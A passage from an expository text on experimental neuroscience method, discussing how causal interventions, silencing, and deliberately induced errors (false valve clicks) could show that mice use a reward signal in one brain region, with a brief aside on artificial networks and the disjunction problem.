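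To say that the mice use the signal, the researchers need to alter it and predict how the mice's choices will change. Suppose the mice normally repeat a choice after 80% of rewards and 40% of failures. If they choose on the basis of region X's signal, then imposing the no-reward pattern after a real reward should bring repeats down from 80% towards 40%. Silencing the region is easier but less informative. It might make the mice repeat equally often after rewards and failures, but so could forgetting which lever they pressed. If the intervention has no effect, the mice may have a backup signal. The resulting claim is also narrower than the original because it covers only choosing between levers, and region X might do something different when the mouse is deciding whether to keep eating.

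In an artificial network these experiments are much cheaper, so there is less excuse for stopping at the decoder.

Explaining errors is the most demanding step, because it requires trials on which region X is wrong. Suppose the water valve clicks when it opens, and on 2% of trials the researchers play the click without delivering water. If region X then shows its reward pattern and the mouse repeats its choice, the mouse has apparently taken the click for a reward. The researchers could impose the no-reward pattern on half of these trials and see whether the mistake goes away. But 1,000 trials would include only 20 false clicks, or 10 in each group. Even if the mice repeated their choice on 8 of the 10 uncorrected trials and 4 of the 10 corrected ones, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Playing false clicks more often would give more trials, but the mice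 would soon learn to ignore the click.

The researchers would also have to defend the word "falsely" against the disjunction problem, since a critic could say that region X correctly represents "click or water". The best answer is that the mice learned to rely on this signal because repeating a choice helps them after water has come, but not after a click alone. That is a claim about what the signal is for, so the researchers need evidence of how the mice learned to use it as well as recordings of what it does now.
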